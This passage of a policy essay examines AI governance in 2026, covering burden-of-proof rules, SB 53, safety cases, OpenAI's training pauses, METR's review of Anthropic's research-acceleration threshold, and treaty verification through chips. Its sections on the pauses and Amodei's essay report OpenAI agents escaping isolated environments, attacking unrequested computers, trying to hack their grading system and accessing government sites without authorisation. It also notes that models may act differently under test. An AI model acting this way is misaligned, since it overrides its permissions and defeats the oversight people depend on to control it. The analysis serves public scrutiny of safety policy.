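Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction. Its main articles never mention extinction, but the preamble names problems of control among the systemic risks, and developers have to take account of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU and Californian laws, covers models released to the public and some internal uses, where a model might get around human oversight.

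California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

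SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required more of developers than SB 53 does. Before training a model, they would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do. A developer with a poor safety plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it, although publication lets outsiders criticise it.

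Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer knows how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. A model can then fall below a fixed threshold that equally capable models once exceeded. The AI Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and update the threshold itself, which helps if officials notice these changes in time.

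### If-then commitments

Some developers have written their own triggers, known as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company promises to apply stated safeguards or hold the model back. In principle this solves the problem of acting before there is proof, because the company agrees on its response while the danger is still hypothetical and nobody has a financial stake in whether the model is dangerous.

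Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

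The wording is precautionary because an expectation is enough and the cause need only be plausible. But Anthropic also judges whether it has met the conditions, and it can rewrite the policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its equivalent framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical.

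### Safety cases

A safety case places the burden of proof on the developer, who must present a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument fails, the work stops. Britain introduced this approach for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must submit a safety case, and a platform may not run until the regulator accepts it.

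Testing alone can rarely make the case for a catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer has to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model fails disastrously in fewer than a fraction p of its uses. If it runs n independent tests and sees no failure, it needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 ÷ p

About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a limit of one failure in a thousand uses, but a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. The tests count only if they resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. A safety case therefore also needs other evidence, such as an explanation of why the model lacks a dangerous ability or why the safeguards would catch its use.

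OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases only an "aspirational north star", saying that the new and complex behaviour that appears at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

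OpenAI's guidelines are company policy, not law, so the same people may write the safety argument, assess it and benefit if it succeeds. Even when an outside body requires such an argument, producing it can become a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

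The table compares who has to show what, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| US benzene case | The agency: that the risk is significant | No new limit |
| EU *Pfizer* case | The regulator: that the risk is scientifically plausible | The regulator may restrict the product |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | The developer: that it has assessed and reduced the risks | Release may go ahead unless the Commission intervenes |
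| California's SB 53 | The developer: that it has published its framework and follows it | Release may go ahead |
| If-then commitment | The company: whether its own trigger has been met | The company decides |
| Strict safety case | The developer: that the system is safe enough | The work stops |

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, isolated computing environments failed to contain OpenAI's models during an incident that involved a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It had also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the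 work it covers.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how the monitoring should work. Automated tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once. This is a small reversal of the burden of proof, because an unexplained alert stops the work without anyone having to prove that the model was doing harm. But the tools rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing.

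The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed cases in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

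In November OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed is useful, but detection and review come before the order, and under the August procedure they could take an hour. How quickly OpenAI can stop a model therefore depends much more on how quickly it notices the problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

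During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A company's decision to give up a release it has already paid for is stronger evidence of restraint than a published policy.

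Still, these decisions are weak evidence of whether if-then commitments work. OpenAI acted after incidents, while its framework was being rewritten, and it chose for itself when to stop and resume. Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. OpenAI's pause also did not bind other companies, and a competitor with closer rivals might have been unwilling to stop for two weeks.

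### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold came closer to a real test, because the company had written the trigger in advance. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher.

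The public learned of the difference because Anthropic had given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to the private report and other internal data. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

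METR published its own estimate the same day. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied performance data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

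With a threshold of 2 and estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, outsiders cannot prove that the threshold has been crossed and Anthropic cannot prove that it has not, so the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that the threshold had probably been crossed already. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

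Cotra also explains that a doubling in the overall pace of progress is a late signal, because the work of individual researchers may have changed far more by then. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to about ten times.

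The public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The safety concern may be sincere, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the race. The redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

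Weeramantry's point about who holds the information applies here, because a regulator who had to prove the speed-up would need documents that only Anthropic has. A law could leave the burden of proof with the regulator but give officials confidential access to such documents. That would answer part of the objection without requiring anyone to prove safety.

### How long to wait for evidence

Critics of early regulation think governments should let the evidence accumulate first. In a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warned that precaution in AI would "limit innovation and discourage adoption" and weaken economic growth. They accept some regulation but argue that exaggerated fears lead to unnecessary barriers where existing or more carefully targeted rules would be enough. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the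 benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether the existential risk is real. He would postpone rules aimed at that risk until regulators know more.

McGinnis's advice is sound if the evidence arrives before the harm and regulators can see it. The benzene workers waited seven years for the agency's calculation, but the agency could at least collect its data while factories carried on as usual. In AI, companies hold much of the best evidence and have commercial reasons to withhold it, so waiting does not by itself make regulators better informed.

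Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which is a stronger alternative to waiting because it does not require anyone to predict which harm will occur. They think restricting who may build powerful models could itself be dangerous, because it would leave society dependent on a few companies and shut out people who might find flaws or build defences. Better computer security or pandemic preparation, by contrast, is useful whether or not advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, so a regulator could pay for it today without first winning an argument about the probability of extinction.

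The July incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI found the weakness, paused and added safeguards, and society recovered, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the safeguards came after the models had affected an outside company. If a later failure were irreversible, adding safeguards afterwards could not undo it.

The *International AI Safety Report*, like the UN panel, warns that waiting for evidence may leave society unprotected. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They also recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to look closely at who is asking for proof, although an interested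 party's request can still be reasonable.

Casper and colleagues want governments to seek the evidence instead of waiting for it, and they list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more openness from developers, so the two camps agree on a good deal of what governments should do now. These measures cost little, and a government can repeal them if the danger proves imaginary. The two camps would still disagree if the reports came back ambiguous, as METR's did. Casper and colleagues would not treat the lack of firm proof as a reason to hold off, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want strong evidence before restricting who may build AI.

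## International agreements to restrain a technology, from ozone to AI

A national law cannot bind a rival abroad, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 bound nobody else. Governments have to agree if everyone is to hold back. They have made such agreements about other dangerous technologies, with very different results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 almost ended production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

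### How the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

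The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. When it was signed, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft measurements largely settled that question within months.

The treaty limited something that officials could count:

consumption = production + imports − exports

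A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, so nobody had to inspect every refrigerator. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The substitutes that made the treaty affordable were therefore partly a result of regulation, since few customers would have paid more for a new chemical while the old one stayed cheap and legal.

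The United States pushed hardest for the Montreal Protocol and stood to gain far more from it than it would spend. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. The estimated benefit of acting alone was about $1.4 trillion, so that would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated the figure tenfold.

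Other countries had less to gain, so the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage them from staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not buy products containing CFCs from them. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not risk having to cut CFCs alone. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid these countries' added costs of switching away from CFCs through a fund that has since spent several billion dollars.

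Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision also binds those who voted against it. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

Some producers violated the ban on CFC-11, one of the main gases the agreement prohibits. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for about five years, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists could detect the violations without permission to enter factories, and they used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

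### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits making or keeping germs and toxins for hostile use, and more than 180 countries belong to it. It created no body to carry out inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country might hold a veto.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts argued about the cause for years, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. By then the Soviet biological weapons programme had employed tens of thousands of people, even though the Soviet Union had helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

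Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and could learn the secrets of drug companies and of US biological defence. These are real difficulties. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly.

Even so, the convention reinforced a taboo, and most members have probably complied. Many never wanted the weapons. President Richard Nixon had given up America's biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. A ban without inspectors can hold when most countries don't want what it forbids, but the leading countries want advanced AI very much.

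### How AI compares

The two treaties suggest seven conditions that make an agreement to restrain a technology more likely to work. The table checks AI against them.

| Condition | Ozone | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Many laboratories could make them | A few leading developers and chip makers, with many followers close behind |
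| Substitutes exist | Other chemicals, within a few years | Other weapons | Weaker or specialised AI for some uses, but nothing replaces a lead |
| A country gains even by acting alone | Yes, on American estimates | Sometimes, as the United States judged in 1969 | Sometimes for safety research, rarely for holding back |
| Staying out is costly | Members restrict trade with outsiders | No penalty | Possible, if members share chips only with each other |
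| Poorer members get help | A fund and extra time | Little | Possible, through cheap access to AI services |
| Limits tighten with the evidence | Yes, by a two-thirds vote | The ban has no numerical limits | Possible, but there is no agreed measure of danger |
| Cheating is visible | Yes, in air samples | Rarely | Partly, because large data centres are hard to hide |

The feature of AI that most favors an international agreement is that few companies make the advanced hardware it uses. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could use control over the supply of these chips and machines to support an agreement, as the ozone treaty used trade restrictions.

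The ozone treaty's restrictions on CFC trade ended for any country that joined, which gave outsiders a reason to join. The United States has so far made China no such offer with its export controls on chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of its leverage, and inspectors will lose the easiest place to count chips.

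The third condition is the hardest to meet. A country that stopped using CFCs protected its own citizens from skin cancer and gave up little, whereas one that stops developing AI may fall behind in medicine, business and war while the danger from its rivals remains.

### Amodei's three steps

The plan that has drawn the most attention came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is the July incident at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

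He thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In the first step of Amodei's plan, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open warnings about its weaknesses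 and had not made it fix them in time. Evaluators who can't order a company to stop may also find problems without getting them fixed.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible. A November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes this step as coordinating with China while keeping the export controls. It also outlines a US law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

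This fear of losing the lead is the main objection to slowing down only in democracies. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. Slowing down uses up a lead less quickly than stopping does. The group estimates that China would need 12 months to catch a leader that stands still, which means it would need 24 to catch one that keeps moving at half China's speed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and that he supports three bills on chips. The answer is reasonable if the lead is as long as people think, but a company that has fallen behind its American competitors may have no lead to use up.

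Critics also question who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on progress could lock in the companies' current ranking. Amodei says Anthropic's example pushes other companies to be safer, and that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to stay in the lead also pushes the others to race.

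These objections are weaker if a public authority sets the limits and applies them to everyone. Amodei favours a law that would do this while leaving American states free to go further in most areas and companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

The second step conflicts with antitrust law, which in the United States normally treats an agreement among competitors to produce less as a cartel. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

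On September 18, 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Karpf notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both responded favourably to the essay. Public praise for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, and US law generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule. But the lawsuit may still make companies reluctant to discuss the details that determine whether a slowdown works.

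Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out newcomers.

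In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause the work and alert other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The companies could agree to this among themselves, hire the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. A legal requirement avoids most of the antitrust problem of a deal between competitors, because each company is obeying the law. It also binds companies that would never have joined voluntarily, but only within the reach of the country that imposes it.

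### Prohibiting superintelligence

Some campaigners consider pacing inadequate. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued for the Future of Life Institute, asks every country to halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement. Companies would need a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it, and executives could face criminal charges for serious harm. Countries would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade limits, and a large group of countries could do it even if the developers' own governments refused to act.

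The most detailed proposed prohibition is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would register all chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip from 2022) and move them to sites that inspectors can monitor. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members could respond to a serious breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force.

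The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that. Sixteen hidden chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need three days. Inspectors can therefore overlook a few small clusters with little harm, but missing one large data centre could defeat the agreement.

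Such a ban could be hard to end even if it turned out to be a mistake. MIRI intends it to last until developers can proceed safely, but someone has to decide when that is. If the decision must be unanimous, a single government can keep the ban in place forever when the vote is on lifting it, or end it while the danger remains when the vote is on renewing it. A majority vote, as in the ozone treaty, would keep one government from doing either, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI.

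A ban would also concentrate power. Two governments would have the most influence over most of the world's computing power, and they might exempt their own military projects. Officials would also learn a great deal about ordinary companies and researchers from the registers used to reveal hidden training runs. However, an unrestrained race could concentrate power too, if one company or country won.

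### Models from nuclear weapons and disease control

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), look to existing institutions. They argue that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

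Nuclear agreements rely on tracking a scarce material, and AI chips could play a similar role. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures how much uranium and plutonium each country has and looks for missing amounts as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium. But its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly checked sites that Iraq had declared. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later.

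Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, from the OPCW, who can enter chemical plants. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, more than 70,000 tonnes. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of any site they suspect, but for over two decades none did. Accusing another country can harm the accusing government, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses it.

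Disease control relies on early warning rather than limits. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report an outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, or it may lead to limits on travel or trade. A similar test could determine which AI incidents must be reported. But countries that report outbreaks may lose trade and tourists, which gives them a reason to delay, and AI developers would have similar reasons to stay quiet.

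An essay on *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a few democracies can't govern risks on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes that the UN General Assembly hold talks on verification before the next major advance, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. A body with wider legitimacy could then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Wider membership makes rules fairer to countries that bear the risk without building the technology, but it can slow negotiations that may have only a year or two to finish. The table compares the main proposals.

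| Proposal | Who is bound | What is limited | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer | Nothing directly | Outside evaluators inside the company | The evaluators report it |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier developers in democratic countries | The rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators, with government support | Depends on the laws that governments pass |
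| Coordination with China | The United States, China and others | For negotiation | For negotiation | For negotiation |
| MIRI's draft | Countries that join, led by the United States and China | Training, chips and dangerous research | An international inspectorate and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| A wider UN process | Countries in general | The most dangerous systems | The UN, regional bodies and independent assessors | Restrictions on the system |

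### What inspectors could check

Inspectors for an AI treaty would start with the chips. Because so few factories can make advanced chips, the treaty could require each factory to report every chip it makes and each owner to report where its chips go. Smugglers have already taken restricted chips to China, so the records would have gaps, and older, unregistered chips would be hard to find.

Large data centres are easier to spot. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines. Ten thousand draw only about 14 megawatts, as many factories do, so a medium-sized site could be mistaken for something else.

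Inspectors who have found a data centre still need a way to learn what its chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should regularly save a small record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat short pieces of it to see whether the log matched the records. They could check a random sample of chips. If a developer hid a banned run on 1 percent of its registered chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

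How much inspectors must see also depends on the rule, and Gan lists the requirements for several rules for pacing AI development. To enforce a complete pause, inspectors must confirm that no computing power goes into training or improving models. If developers may use only older models for AI research, inspectors need to know which model each research team is using. A cap on risk is the most demanding, because inspectors have to assess the hazard itself.

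Inspectors could answer many of these questions by reading companies' internal documents and talking to staff. A company may accept this from an American non-profit. The US government seems much less likely to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, or China to let Americans into its laboratories, for the same reason the United States gave in 2001 when it rejected biological weapons inspections. Governments might accept equipment that confirms compliance with a rule without revealing the model, but engineers would have to build it and both sides would have to trust it.

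Verification need not be perfect to deter cheating. In the two-developer race described earlier, a developer gained 20 by racing instead of taking care. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and the penalty is F, cheating doesn't pay when

d × F > 20

At a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 40, and at 10 percent it must exceed 200. The formula assumes that the cheat will still be weak enough to punish. If a secret project could produce a decisive advantage, inspectors would have to find it before it was complete, because a large penalty could not make up for finding it late. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 hidden H100s would take over nine months to reach 10^26 operations.

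### What inspectors would miss

Better training methods are the largest gap in any system that restrains AI by controlling chips. A researcher can carry a new technique across a border in her head, and a developer that uses it gets a stronger model from the same hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that such algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable at the time. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

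Most of these models would therefore fall below the threshold in California's SB 53, and the same could happen under a treaty. Ho and colleagues estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same level of capability. If E is the yearly gain in efficiency, a capability that takes C operations today will take

C ÷ E^t

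operations after t years. At E = 6, something that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, governments would have to divide the cap by six every year, and before long they would be regulating ordinary computers.

This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a cap on chips, because ideas need no special equipment and governments would have to police what scientists write and discuss. But researchers need many experiments to learn which ideas work, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on a developer's total computing power could therefore slow progress in methods, while a limit on single training runs might do little.

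Ending a cap on model size can also be dangerous, because developers may be able to scale up suddenly. Gan notes that the computing power used for training has doubled about every six months, which means it has quadrupled every year. If chips kept accumulating at that rate during a two-year ban on larger models, and methods kept improving sixfold a year, the first developer to resume would have the equivalent of 4² × 6², or 576, times as much computing power as before. Both would probably slow down if nobody could build larger models, so the increase should be smaller. Lifting the cap in stages would reduce it further.

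Inspectors would also struggle to find stolen models, since a copy needs no training run. They could instead test models and limit their capabilities directly, which would account for better methods. But tests can miss abilities that people discover only later, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Governments would probably need to monitor both chips and capabilities, with people inside the companies who can explain why the two measures give different results.

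### Where governments stand

The United States opposes international rules for AI but has begun to talk with China about the dangers of AI. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", as Aguirre reports. That week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Amodei and Altman told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on common testing standards and on disclosing incidents.

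Days later, Trump and China's President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Without an agreed definition, each side can decide that an embarrassing event doesn't count. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

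In the United States, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If it became binding, audits of American companies could later provide some of the evidence that an international agreement needs.

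When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Before the meeting, Bessent had said that the two sides expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

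The military pledge is easier to accept than a limit on development, because neither leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake and the promise is easy to keep. It restricts how armies use AI but leaves companies in both countries free to build stronger models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the issues that the meeting left unresolved. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power.

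Other governments have promised more. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call would not have taken effect under a rule like the ozone treaty's, which required the participation of countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals.

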